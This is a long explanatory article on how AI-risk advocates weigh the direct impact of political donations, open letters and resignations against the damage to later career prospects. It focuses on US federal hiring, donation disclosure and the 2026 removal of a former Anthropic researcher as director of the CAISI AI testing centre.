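# Weighing career capital against direct impact in AI-risk advocacy

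## What career capital is, and why political engagement puts it at risk

People who fear that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe can act politically by donating to candidates, signing open letters, speaking to journalists or resigning in protest. Any of these may do good immediately, but may also make it harder for the same person to get a job or be listened to some years later. People in the small field that works on AI risk discuss this as a trade-off between direct impact and career capital. Most of the discussion concerns the United States, where donations to candidates are public and the federal government may want to hire people who understand AI.

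### The terms

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers, made career capital a standard idea in this field. In 80,000 Hours' *Career capital*, Todd (2026) uses the term for the skills, connections and credentials that put a person in a better position to make a difference later. He also includes character and financial runway, which is how long a person could live comfortably without an income. He counts reputation and past achievements as credentials, along with degrees. Political activity most obviously affects reputation.

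In *Which jobs put you in the best long-term position?*, an older 80,000 Hours chapter, Todd recalls that he had not yet come up with the idea of career capital when he founded the organisation. He thinks that if he had, he would probably have judged finance the better investment in himself, and that he would have been wrong. According to *Career capital*, a wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people who try to do the most good they can with limited resources), the value of career capital is roughly proportional to the working years a person has left.

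Direct impact is the good that an act does, apart from its effect on the person's later career. Todd gives the example of a graduate who can either work at a nonprofit for two years or spend those years at Deloitte, the professional services firm, and then move to a nonprofit. Starting at Deloitte makes sense only if the graduate then enters the nonprofit at a significantly more senior level. Otherwise, the graduate has given up two years of useful work for nothing. The nonprofit may also be the better training, since the graduate learns about the problem and meets other people who work on it, so career capital and direct impact do not always conflict.

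The Deloitte recruit gives up some good now to gain career capital. Political engagement reverses this trade-off, since the donor or signatory risks career capital to do some good now.

To compare the two sides fairly, a person has to ask what would have happened otherwise. A campaign gains little from a donation that replaces somebody else's. Similarly, the public loses little when one applicant for a government post drops out and an equally good one takes the job.

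Option value is the value of keeping a choice open. A researcher with no plan to enter government may still decline to make political donations, in case an unusually important post comes up. *Considerations around career costs of political donations* (2025), a forum post whose author consulted several experts and people with first-hand experience, describes this motive among technical people. Keeping such an option open is valuable only to the extent that the person might actually use it.

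### Forms of engagement and the traces they leave

A donation to a candidate leaves the most exact record. Such donations, known in the US as hard money, go directly to the campaign, and the law caps them and makes them public. According to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* (2026), an individual may give a candidate up to $3,500 per election, or $7,000 across the primary and general elections. Campaigns value hard money because they can choose whether to spend it on staff, rallies or their own advertisements.

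Anyone can look up a federal donor by name online, and state-level donations are public too. Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings also list donors' employers. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, used this information to count 302 donations from Anthropic employees by the end of March 2026. The donations totaled more than $880,000, an average of over $12,500 per donor, so they came from roughly seventy people. The filings can be wrong, though. They listed one donor of $17,500 as an OpenAI employee although that person had left for Anthropic in 2024.

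People other than employers also look up political donations. A commenter on Neyman's *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* (2025) admits to searching for other people's donations outside any hiring process, because the results were interesting.

The FEC lists an individual's gifts only once they add up to $200, so some small donations may never appear in a campaign's filings, although people who warn against small gifts seem to believe that some do. One commenter on *Consider not donating under $100 to political candidates* (2025) writes that even small gifts from several elections ago can do damage. A donor cannot lawfully give a candidate a useful sum in secret. Another commenter points out that the law limits anonymous cash gifts to $50, and that giving through a straw donor (somebody who passes on another person's money under their own name) risks trouble with federal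 authorities.

Two other channels for political money work differently:

- A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums, mostly on advertising, but may not coordinate that spending with a candidate. Its donors are public. By May 2026, on Transformer's count, AI-related super PACs had directed $25 million towards races involving candidates friendly or unfriendly to their views on regulation.
- A 501(c)(4) group, which takes its name from a section of the tax code, is an advocacy organisation. It may campaign for or against candidates so long as this is not its main activity, and it may not hand money to their campaigns. It need not publish its donors, so a gift to one can stay between the giver and the group.

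Open letters are meant to be public, because the signatories' names give them weight, and the list of names usually stays online for as long as anyone keeps a copy. Op-eds, interviews and social media posts are also meant to be public and usually stay online. Public statements vary widely in reach. A newspaper interview turns up in the first search on a person's name, while a remark on a panel may be heard only by the people in the room.

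An employer and close colleagues will know about a resignation anyway, but other people will learn of it only if the person publicly states their reasons. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, left OpenAI in 2024 after expressing concern that the company cared more about "shiny products" than about safety. Two years later, Transformer repeated the remark in an article about who was giving money to whom. By then Leike headed a research team at Anthropic, so the remark had not prevented him from working at AI companies. His case doesn't show how a government office would view it.

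### The kinds of government job

How much a political record matters depends heavily on the job a person might later want. Most federal employees are civil servants, who are supposed to be hired on merit and who stay on when the administration changes. Holtzman Vogel's *New Federal Rule Removes Civil Service Protections for High-Ranking Career Employees* (2026), a law firm note citing a White House fact sheet, puts the whole federal workforce at 2.1 million, while the *Considerations* post gives about 2.4 million for the civil service alone.

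Political appointees are officials whom an administration chooses to carry out its agenda and who normally leave with it. The White House Presidential Personnel Office (PPO) vets them. IBTimes UK's *Trump Strips Protections From 8,000 Federal Workers* (2026) gives their number as about 4,000, which matches the total in the *Considerations* post, the source of the breakdown in the table.

| Kind of post | Approximate number | Basis of hiring and removal |
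|---|---|---|
| Federal workforce, nearly all of it civil service | 2.1 million | Merit hiring; for most, removal for cause with rights of appeal |
| Schedule Policy/Career, within the civil service | 8,000 | Merit hiring; removal at will |
| Political appointees who need Senate confirmation | 1,300 | Chosen by the president; mostly heads of agencies and their senior officials |
| Political appointees who do not | 500 | Chosen by the president; mostly White House staff |
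| Political members of the Senior Executive Service | 750 | Chosen by the administration for senior management |
| Schedule C | 1,500 | Chosen by the administration for more junior policy work |

The Senior Executive Service is the government's corps of senior managers. Most of its members are career officials, and the 750 are the minority who are political appointees. In July 2025 President Trump created Schedule G, another class of appointee, for people who make or advocate policy. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes these as non-career posts whose holders are generally expected to leave when the president does.

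Schedule Policy/Career covers far fewer posts than the figure cited early in the forum debate. The *Considerations* post puts the number at about 50,000, which was still the official estimate when the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, issued the final rule in February 2026. Agencies had proposed roughly that many, about 2% of the workforce, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Eases Path to Firing Federal Workers in Landmark Rule* (2026). The order Trump signed on 3 June 2026 moved only about 8,000, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). MeriTalk's *Trump Signs Executive Order Transferring 8,000 Feds Into Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) reports a senior official as saying that 97% of these posts are at grade GS-15 (the top of the ordinary pay scale) or above, and that the administration had no plans at that time to add more.

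OPM's rule exempts people in these posts from the usual removal procedures and appeals, so an agency can quickly dismiss them for misconduct, poor performance or obstructing presidential directives. On paper, hiring stays non-partisan, and the White House also rules out removing people for their political affiliation. The official texts therefore don't support the *Considerations* post's claim that the category lacks the traditional protections against partisan screening, as far as hiring is concerned. But someone who can no longer appeal has less defence if a manager later ignores the rules.

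Officials and critics disagree about this. According to FedScoop's *Nearly 8,000 federal positions lose workforce protections under Trump order* (2026), OPM's director, Scott Kupor, told reporters that there would be no loyalty tests and that the PPO had no part in hiring or removing these employees. Everett Kelley, who leads the largest federal employees' union, replied that workers would now fear for their jobs if they reported waste or abuse. Two advocacy organisations were challenging the policy in court. Some of the affected posts deal with AI, so the dispute matters to this field, but mainly to its senior people, because a junior technical hire would rarely hold one of the 8,000 posts.

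People who work on AI risk are more likely to join the civil service than to take a political post. *Considerations* suggests that only a tiny fraction of the 4,000 political posts are at all relevant to AI safety. A more typical ambition would be a senior role at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, formerly the AI Safety Institute. *Considerations* guesses that a role suited to a very senior technical person with a deep understanding of AI risk opens about once a year.

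Congressional offices hire outside this system. A job there marks a person politically even if they make no donations. 80,000 Hours' *Which jobs best advance your career?* cautions that working for a politician will associate someone with a single party.

### How the question became pressing

*Consider not donating under $100 to political candidates*, a short warning published in May 2025, began the current debate. It reported that several people in AI governance knew of colleagues who had accidentally ruled themselves out of policy jobs by donating less than $10. It argued that a donation of about $3 does almost nothing for a candidate but could significantly damage the donor's career, and that donors may not yet know they will one day want a government job. It acknowledged that these accounts were second-hand, and it named no cases.

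Five months later, both the sums and the possible benefit grew. On 20 October 2025 Alex Bores, a New York legislator and the main author of the RAISE Act, a state AI safety law, announced a run for Congress. Two days later Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote the AI safety bills SB 1047 and SB 53, announced one too. Eric Neyman, who writes about AI safety and political giving, urged readers to donate to both men. In *Consider donating to AI safety champion Scott Wiener* (2025), he reminded them that political donations are public record.

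Both men were Democrats seeking office under a Republican administration, so the obvious risk to a donor came from that administration. Donating to Wiener carried a second risk because he was running for Nancy Pelosi's seat before she had said whether she would retire. A donor who backs a challenger to a powerful incumbent can lose standing within the incumbent's party.

The *Considerations* post, published the same month, argued that advice on political donations should differ from person to person, depending on the jobs each might plausibly hold. If everyone who understood AI safety gave to every politician who supported it, fewer such people could work in government. If they all refused, the politicians who had taken up the cause would face well-funded super PACs without their help.

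Someone deciding whether to donate, sign a public statement, speak out or resign is comparing two quantities. The first is the act's direct impact, meaning how much better things go than if the person had stayed out of it. The second is how much more good the person would have done than the next-best candidate in later jobs that the act puts out of reach. This second quantity is smaller the more likely it is that the person would never have sought such a job, or would not have got it anyway.

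## How a donation record can affect a hiring decision

A donation can keep an applicant from getting a job only if a filing names them as the donor, someone involved in the hiring searches for their name, and that person holds the donation against them. Federal rules on what filings must contain are public and fairly clear. But employers usually make hiring decisions in private, so much of what people in AI safety believe about the effect of donations rests on anecdotes.

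### From the gift to a searchable entry

A person who gives a few dollars online usually pays through a platform, most often ActBlue for Democrats and WinRed for Republicans. ActBlue describes itself as technically a political action committee that serves as a conduit, meaning that it passes on money donors have directed to a named candidate. Such a gift is legally an earmarked contribution. According to the FEC's *Earmarked contributions* (2018), a conduit must forward the money within ten days. If the conduit is a registered political committee, it must also disclose each gift, whatever the amount, in its next report to the FEC and in a report sent to the campaign with the money.

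The $200 threshold for naming donors applies to the campaign's own filing. *Tony McDonald v. FEC challenges itemization of certain conduit contributions (25-153)* (Baker, 2025) explains that the rule for conduits such as ActBlue has no threshold. A $3 gift through ActBlue can therefore be missing from the candidate's filing and still appear under the donor's name in ActBlue's. People who warn against tiny gifts are right that they can leave a record, despite the $200 threshold. A donor who instead sends a $50 cheque directly to the campaign, and gives it nothing else, may never appear by name.

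The conduit must report the donor's name and mailing address, along with the amount, date and recipient of the gift, but it has to report the donor's occupation and employer only for gifts above $200. Someone looking up an applicant with a common name may not be able to tell whether a $10 donor is that applicant. A $3,500 entry that lists an AI company as the donor's employer leaves much less doubt.

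Small donations also stay on the public record. Tony McDonald gave $1 to Marianne Williamson's presidential campaign through ActBlue in June 2019 (Fifth Circuit, 2026) and $50 through a conduit in 2023 (FEC, 2025). He sued in February 2025 to have both removed from the record, arguing that publishing the names of people who give $200 or less violates the First Amendment. A district judge dismissed the suit. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, upheld the dismissal in March 2026 and, according to the FEC's summary, found the harms he feared merely speculative. The judges decided only that McDonald had not shown an injury that would let him sue, and did not examine whether employers use the records. A donor who had lost a job over a gift would have a stronger claim, if they could find out that the gift was the reason.

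### Who looks

Political appointments get the closest check. *Considerations around career costs of political donations* gives the fullest account of it in the AI safety debate. Its anonymous author talked to about seven policy people and showed a draft to some of them. According to this account, the Presidential Personnel Office (PPO) looks at an applicant's party affiliation and public statements and tries to test for loyalty, but it gives more weight to donation history than to the rest. It may miss statements that are hard to find.

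This is probably partly because donations are easy to search. To judge a podcast interview, a vetter has to find it, listen to it and decide what the speaker meant. A donation's date, amount and recipient are all listed in one database. The author notes that administrations have to sort through many people quickly, and so they rely on rough signals. A donation is an especially rough signal for people who vote on a single issue, because the filings don't record motive. A researcher who gave to Alex Bores because of the RAISE Act looks the same in them as any other donor to a Democrat.

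Vetters may look at a spouse's donations too, but the author thinks these matter less, and only for heavily scrutinised political posts. Civil service hiring managers have traditionally not considered donations. The author mentions speculation that the Trump administration considers them, calls the practice abnormal and illegal, and doubts that anyone checks systematically.

### One author's estimates, job by job

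The author has heard that a $25 donation to Hillary Clinton, made years earlier, kept someone out of a fairly important political appointment, and has heard "many other stories that rhyme with this". The stories are all second-hand, and none identifies the person or the post. Rejected candidates seldom learn the real reason, so some of these people may have lost out to a rival or because of an objection they were never told about. The author believes that applicants can overcome small donations, especially if the money did not go to a direct opponent of Trump.

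People in policy told the author that some important appointments had been hard to fill because all the best candidates had donated to Democrats. This is plausible, since nearly everybody who works in policy follows politics and has donated to somebody. Many of them regret it. If the claim is true, the screening is strict enough to leave posts empty, and a qualified person with no donation history would probably be unusually valuable to an administration. Such people are more common among engineers than among policy staff.

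The author estimates that giving more than $10,000 to Democrats currently makes it about 20% harder to get a civil service job. The author doesn't define "harder", but the most natural reading is that an applicant with a 30% chance of getting a post would have a 24% chance after donating. The author compares this handicap to lacking a security clearance, which many successful applicants don't have when they apply. The handicap is larger for more prominent roles, so someone applying to direct a testing centre has more reason to worry than someone applying to be an analyst there. The author had not heard of a small donation preventing anyone from getting a civil service job.

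The author thinks that donations hardly matter for engineers and researchers below leadership level. The main evidence is the account of one trusted contact inside the federal government, who had dealt with such cases under Trump and reported some fighting over the issue but little effect. One contact can know only a few offices, but this one had seen actual hiring, so the claim is better supported than the story about the $25.

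**Congressional and think-tank staff.** Some congressional offices, and occasionally think tanks, consider an applicant's party and donations. A member of Congress may lawfully prefer staff who share their politics. A donation to the member's party would presumably not hurt an applicant.

In the author's view, giving to both parties does not make a donor neutral. To make up for past gifts, a donor would probably need a good story about a change of heart, no earlier switch of party, and about five times as much money for the new side. Somebody who gave Bores the legal maximum of $7,000 would need to give Republican candidates about $35,000. Even then, the money would only repair the damage. The civil service does not favour donors, and for political posts a gift is only one of many ways to build connections, though gifts above $1 million may be an exception.

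All these figures come from a self-described technical person, who asks readers to treat them with caution. More than once, one reviewer thought the bar for an item was too high while another thought it was too low. The author takes this as a sign that the bar was a fair middle, but the reviewers may equally have been guessing. The estimates date from October 2025, and both the application form and the law have changed since.

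### What the law forbids and what agencies have asked

The Civil Service Reform Act prohibits federal managers from discriminating against employees or applicants because of their political affiliation, as the National Law Review's *Perspective- The Fox is Now Guarding the Hen House* (2026) notes. A manager who rejected a civil service applicant they would otherwise have hired because the applicant had donated to a Democrat would almost certainly break this rule. Most employees can complain to the Office of Special Counsel, an agency that Congress meant to be free of the president's direction. But a manager who looks up an applicant's donations in a public database leaves no record in the applicant's file, and can nearly always point to some other difference between two candidates.

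Since 2025 the federal government has asked job applicants about politics more openly. In January of that year Trump ordered a new hiring plan for the federal workforce, and in May OPM told agencies to put four essay questions in every job announcement at grade GS-5, a junior grade, or above (Government Executive, 2025). Bloomberg Tax's *Federal Job Seekers Will Be Quizzed on Trump's Executive Orders* gives nursing assistants, park rangers and firefighters as examples, with base salaries from $32,357. One question asked applicants how they would help advance the president's executive orders and policy priorities, and invited them to pick one or two that were significant to them. Bloomberg Tax found it similar to a question that applicants for top political jobs had to answer.

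OPM soon softened the policy. It told agency heads in a notice that the answers must not decide whether a candidate was qualified (Bloomberg Law, *Federal Hiring Office Walks Back Essay Questions for New Hires*, 2025). It also warned managers against using them as an "ideological litmus test" (Government Executive, *OPM deemphasizes ‘favorite EO’ essay following legal challenge*, 2025). Three unions still sued in November, and OPM director Kupor replied that the essays were strictly optional (Bloomberg Government, *Federal Unions Sue Over ‘Loyalty Question’ in Trump Hiring*, 2025).

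On 11 September 2026, Judge George O'Toole, a federal judge in Boston, ordered the government to stop asking job applicants the "loyalty question". Raymond's *US judge blocks Trump administration's 'loyalty' question for job applicants* reports that, according to the unions, more than 70,000 postings had included it. O'Toole noted that agencies had asked it of applicants for jobs as crane operators and couriers of nuclear materials. He found that the unions would probably succeed in showing that the government had no legitimate interest in civil service applicants' political beliefs. His order is preliminary, and Common Dreams' *Federal Court Blocks Trump's 'Loyalty Question' on Civil Service Job Applications* reports that he refused to stop agencies from considering answers they had already collected. What people wrote or left blank before the ruling may therefore still affect them.

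Four days after the order, The Daily Beast's *Trump Defies Judge Over ‘Loyalty’ Test for New Goons* counted at least 38 live job advertisements in four departments that still had the question. It also found the question in a posting for a senior job in OPM's own legal department. An intelligence office's advertisement told all applicants that they must answer it, which is hard to reconcile with Kupor's description. Several health department listings allowed "hiring managers and agency leadership" to review the answers. OPM had replaced the question by 25 September, according to Government Executive's *Following court order, OPM replaces “favorite EO” question for jobseekers* (2026).

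The essay question matters here because it weakens the assumption that ordinary civil service hiring ignores politics. It did not ask about donations, and nothing in the case suggests that agencies compared the answers with FEC filings. Technical applicants to AI posts would nearly always have applied above GS-5, so they would have been asked it. An applicant could have written an acceptable answer or a bad one whether they had donated to a Democrat or to nobody.

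In January 2025 the Associated Press, citing a US official, reported that incoming Trump officials were asking career civil servants at the National Security Council whom they had voted for, what political contributions they had made and what they had posted online. Mike Waltz, the incoming national security adviser, had already said publicly that he wanted staff aligned with the president's agenda. The council is part of the White House, and its career staff are mostly on loan from other agencies, so a president has more freedom to choose people there than in the Commerce Department. The report supports the author's view that prominence matters, and it makes it harder to dismiss the screening of career staff as rumour.

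### After the hire

A donation could also matter after someone is hired, especially in the 8,000 Schedule Policy/Career posts, where agencies can dismiss staff at will. These posts are in 54 agencies, according to Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *How the return of the spoils system could reshape U.S. federal science*. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, estimates that the loss of protection could affect up to 816 workers who support federal science and technology. Rock-Torcivia does not say how many of these workers work on AI.

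The rule that created the category still forbids political discrimination, but OPM says the employing agencies will enforce the ban instead of the Office of Special Counsel. OPM has given them a template policy that covers political discrimination and retaliation against whistleblowers. The National Law Review commentary objects that agencies need not adopt the template, and that the official who hears a complaint may be a presidential appointee or report to one. Someone who believed their agency had removed them over an old donation would therefore have to persuade that same agency.

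Kupor answers that the rule concerns conduct. He told reporters that employees may hold any political views, provided that they carry out lawful orders. Max Stier, who heads the Partnership for Public Service, a nonpartisan nonprofit, expects the government to use the category to replace experts with political supporters, according to FedScoop's *Roughly 50,000 could lose federal workforce protections under new OPM rule*. FedScoop also reports that OPM gave no details of what it would count as a loyalty test. Democracy Forward, the legal group that represents the rule's opponents, said that politically motivated hirings and firings had already occurred since Trump took office, in a statement quoted in *Trump administration plans to reclassify 50,000 federal workers* (Luhby, 2026). Luhby's report gives no examples, and Democracy Forward has an interest in making the claim because it is challenging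 the rule in court.

Two lawsuits challenge the category. In one, the *Amended Complaint* (2026), filed three weeks after Trump's order and published by the advocacy group Protect Democracy, argues that the change strips career staff of protections that Congress gave them. FEDagent's *Federal Workforce Shift Begins as 8,000 Positions Move into Schedule Policy/Career* describes the other, which is before a federal court in Maryland. The administration has defended some dismissals on a broader theory, that the Civil Service Reform Act usurps powers that Article II gives to the president. If courts accepted this theory, the ban on political discrimination might lose much of its force for civil servants outside the 8,000 posts too. In October 2026 Judge Jesse Furman of the federal court in Manhattan rejected it, writing that accepting it would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional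 system", as Wagner (2026) reports in *Judge*. A higher court could still disagree.

### What researchers have measured

In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (2023), Spenkuch, Teso and Xu matched federal personnel records with voter registrations from 1997 to 2019, a period with three changes of party in the White House. Political appointees turned over sharply with each new president, but the party make-up of the civil service did not follow the president's party. This is strong evidence that partisan screening of career staff was at most rare before 2020. The data end in 2019, so they can't show what has happened since January 2025, and voter registration is a different signal from a donation.

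The same economists found that when a procurement officer's party did not match the president's, the contracts that officer oversaw ran over budget by about 8% more than average. They attribute this to lower morale, not sabotage. A government that wants politically aligned staff may therefore be responding to a real difference in performance, even where the law forbids it to choose them by party.

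In an experiment on private employers, *Does Politics Influence Hiring?* (Gift and Gift, 2015), 1,200 made-up résumés went to employers advertising jobs in two counties, one very liberal and one very conservative. Some résumés showed a party affiliation and others didn't. Applicants from the locally unpopular party received fewer callbacks than those with no affiliation, while applicants from the popular party did no better than those with none. This resembles the anonymous author's description of government hiring, where the wrong donation hurts and the right one barely helps. The effect on donors should be smaller than the effect on these applicants, though, because employers could see the affiliation on the résumé but would have to look up a donation, and most probably never do.

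### Private employers

Federal law does not bar private employers from choosing staff by their politics, though many states restrict it. New York protects people who campaign or raise funds for a candidate outside working hours. The District of Columbia treats political affiliation as a protected characteristic, much like religion. California, where most of the leading AI companies have their headquarters, forbids employers to control or direct their employees' political activities. Applicants would find a violation as hard to prove against an AI company as against a federal agency, but an AI company has less motive to commit one. Transformer's count of donors at Anthropic showed that political giving is common in at least one of these companies.

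Finance is an exception because a federal rule gives investment firms good reason to ask applicants about their political donations. Under the rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2010, a firm loses its fees from a state or local government for two years if one of its "covered associates" (mainly executives and the people who seek government clients) gives more than a small sum to an official with influence over the choice of firm. The original limits were $350 per election for a candidate the associate could vote for and $150 for any other. The rule can cover a gift to a state officeholder who is running for Congress, if the state office carries that influence. It can also cover gifts that a recruit made before joining, up to two years back for people who seek government clients. The rule applies to both parties alike, so the applicant's views are irrelevant.

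Employees who lead an organisation face a different audience. Apart from very rich people who put millions into elections, the anonymous author knows of no one whose donations affected their ability to run an organisation that did not work directly with government, or changed how the public saw it. Brendan Eich is a well-known counterexample. Eich, who created the programming language JavaScript and co-founded Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, gave $1,000 in 2008 to the campaign for Proposition 8, a California ballot measure that banned same-sex marriage. California's disclosure rules made the gift public, and it drew criticism online in 2012 while he was Mozilla's chief technology officer, but he kept that job.

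Mozilla made Brendan Eich chief executive on 24 March 2014. Some employees called on him to step down over a $1,000 donation he had made six years earlier to the campaign to ban same-sex marriage in California, and the dating site OkCupid asked Firefox users to switch to another browser. He resigned on 3 April. Mozilla maintained that the decision was his own and that the board had tried to keep him in another role. Whether or not he left by choice, the donation had made it impractical for him to lead the organisation.

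How far this applies to a donor who cares about AI risk is less clear. Eich donated to support a measure that took a right away from some of his own colleagues and users, and people objected to that cause specifically. A donation to a congressional candidate supports many positions at once and is much more common among executives. Eich's career also recovered, and he went on to co-found Brave, a rival browser company. His case still refutes the general claim. It suggests that the danger is greatest for people who become the public face of an organisation that depends on goodwill from both parties, such as a standards body or a think tank that advises Congress. Some think tanks protect their neutrality by refusing money from people who seem partisan, although the author thinks this matters mainly to those who might give $1 million or more in their lifetime.

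### Costs inside the donor's own party

A donor can also offend people on their own side. According to the anonymous author, the Trump administration cares more about loyalty to Trump than to the Republican Party, and it dislikes gifts to Republicans who have opposed him. A conservative who wants an appointment therefore cannot assume that donating only to Republicans is safe.

Among Democrats, the usual offence is backing a challenger against a sitting member. In 2019 the committee that runs the party's House campaigns announced that it would not work with consultants and firms that helped such challengers, a policy it kept for two years. The ban did not cover donors, but it shows that party officials are willing to punish disloyalty among people who depend on them for work, which would include anyone who wants a career as a Democratic staffer.

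Scott Wiener's early donors ran this risk for only about two weeks, until Nancy Pelosi announced on 6 November 2025 that she would not run again. Donors who waited for her announcement avoided the risk.

A donor's choice of candidates can look odd even when it offends nobody. The anonymous author advises people who already support one party to give to some of its mainstream politicians too, because a record of donations only to AI safety champions can seem "very one-track-minded and weird". A party official may suspect that such a donor would leave as soon as the other side made a better offer on AI.

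## Costs that come from association with an employer, a movement or colleagues

An administration may turn an applicant down because of where they used to work or which movement they belong to, even if they have never donated to a politician. Officials, journalists or campaigners can also hold one person's donations against everyone who works with that person. Someone who considers only how a donation might affect their own job prospects will overlook both risks.

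### Ties to effective altruism and AI safety

*Considerations around career costs of political donations* suggests that public ties to AI safety or effective altruism (EA) may close off more government jobs than party affiliation does, and that this was true under Biden as well as Trump. This is plausible, because a Democrat hiring under Biden would not have minded a donation to a Democrat but might well have worried that someone from a small movement with very rich backers had their own agenda.

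The evidence from the Biden years is mixed. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that some staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses the AI testing centre, were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, a safety researcher with ties to the movement. The department still appointed him the next month.

Others entered government with less trouble. Jason Matheny, who had founded a Georgetown University centre on technology and security, held several senior White House roles between March 2021 and June 2022. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that a top Biden technology adviser used a little-known law to hire staff who, like the adviser, had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy,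 a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving, funded the salaries of fellows who worked in the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

The movement seems to have helped these people get into government, but the tie may hurt some of them under a later administration. The Examiner's article, which reported that some people saw a conflict of interest in the arrangement, appeared almost four years after Matheny left the White House. Under Trump, though, the best-documented case of a lost job involves a former employer, and none of the accounts of it mentions effective altruism.

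### The removal of Collin Burns

The employer, Anthropic, refused in February 2026 to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to Fox News, Trump called it a "radical left, woke company" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, made it the first American company to be designated a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued, calling the designation retaliation that violated its First Amendment rights.

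The Anthropic dispute was about two months old when the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI, its AI testing centre. Burns held the post for less than a week. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, which relies on the Washington Post, reports that he lost it after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, also reports that the White House abruptly asked him to resign, but presents the link to the Anthropic feud only as the view of some officials.

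According to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, a Commerce Department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. A spokesman praised the scientific leadership of the new choice, Chris Fall. The department did not deny in either statement that Anthropic was the reason. In Mitchell's account, the department changed its mind while Burns was still going through onboarding, whereas the Journal reported that he was already leading the centre.

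None of these reports mentions political donations. If the Post is right about the motive, Burns would have lost the job even if he had never donated. If an Anthropic researcher declined to give Alex Bores $7,000 in October 2025 in order to stay eligible for a senior job under Trump, that restraint had probably helped very little by April 2026. A clean donation record is most useful to applicants who have nothing more serious against them.

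The case supports few broader conclusions because it concerns one prominent post at the height of one dispute. Burns had also worked at OpenAI, and nobody reported that as a problem, so the administration seems to have objected to a particular company and not to safety research or AI labs in general. The Commerce Department had picked him, presumably after seeing his CV. The objection came from the White House, which fits the earlier evidence that screening gets stricter as posts become more prominent.

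But people outside Anthropic cannot be sure that a vetter would draw the same distinction. Hegseth mocked the company's "defective altruism" when he announced the designation. Months before the dispute, a former Trump official told the Washington Examiner that Anthropic was "at the epicenter" of effective altruism. A researcher at a safety nonprofit might reasonably fear being lumped in with the company, but this is conjecture, as no reported case shows it happening.

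The objection may also fade. In June 2026 the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models, then lifted the restrictions after nearly three weeks. A donation record outlasts most quarrels between a company and a president, so a young Anthropic employee who expects to apply under a later administration has more reason to be careful about donating than Burns's experience alone would suggest.

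### What the post was worth afterwards

People hold back from donating partly to keep a chance at jobs like this one, so it matters how much influence the job has. Fall led the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Within weeks of his arrival, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while agencies carried out a new executive order. The Hindustan Times reprint adds that the White House had the centre take down an announcement of work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company, and that a national security memo on AI threats left CAISI out.

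In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities, and again left CAISI out, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Fall resigned the same month. The administration gave no reason, but a Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that his appointment was always meant to be temporary. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks.

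It had still not done so by November. That month, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* described a centre with no permanent leader, no published research and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. The centre was by then called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials told AP that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously because they feared repercussions for people who still worked there, which suggests that civil servants expect to suffer for what their former colleagues say.

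In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information, reported a plan to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had reportedly invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the centre six months earlier, which would be around the time Burns lost the directorship.

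All this makes it less worthwhile to protect one's chances of becoming director. *Considerations* guessed that a suitable senior role opens about once a year. The directorship fell vacant twice between April and July, and neither Burns nor Fall held it long enough to change much. The case for protecting one's chances of getting a less senior post is stronger, because in June the staff were still testing models and advising other agencies, and OpenAI thought the centre useful enough to ask the government to give it more resources.

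Critics quoted by AP fear that, as the work moves towards the White House, officials will alter or bury findings that the industry dislikes. Others think that people closer to the president will get more attention and perhaps more money. If the optimists are right, the most valuable jobs are moving to the part of government that most closely examines donations and, in Burns's case, former employers. Anyone who wants such a job would then have more need for restraint, but restraint would be less likely to be enough for people whose employer counts against them.

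### When one person's politics count against colleagues

A donation can affect the donor's colleagues because federal filings list employers, which lets anyone add up what a company's staff have given. Transformer's election tracker lists $5.29 million in individual donations from Anthropic employees to AI-related political organisations. Six gifts to one group, Public First, make up well over half of that total, which also includes 80 donations to Bores worth $263,000 and 69 to Scott Wiener worth $202,199. The tracker includes a caveat that employees' donations may not reflect the company's views.

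Groups hostile to a company have less reason than others to distinguish between its employees. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative campaign group, claims that 99.8% of donations by Anthropic's founders, board and employees went to Democrats, and on that basis calls the company's staff "a pipeline of left-wing ideologues". That description includes employees who gave nothing. The figure comes from a report written to discredit both Anthropic and EA organisations, but public filings make such figures easy to produce.

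A company can also be criticized for its investors' donations. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats* discussed those gifts alongside the government's decision in August 2025 to approve Anthropic as an AI vendor. An anonymous former Trump official told the paper that the company was a "safe haven for Biden officials". But all these donations were already public when the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract that July and when the government approved it in August. The government broke with Anthropic later, over the terms on which the military could use its models. This order of events suggests that critics used the donations to attack Anthropic in a dispute that had other causes.

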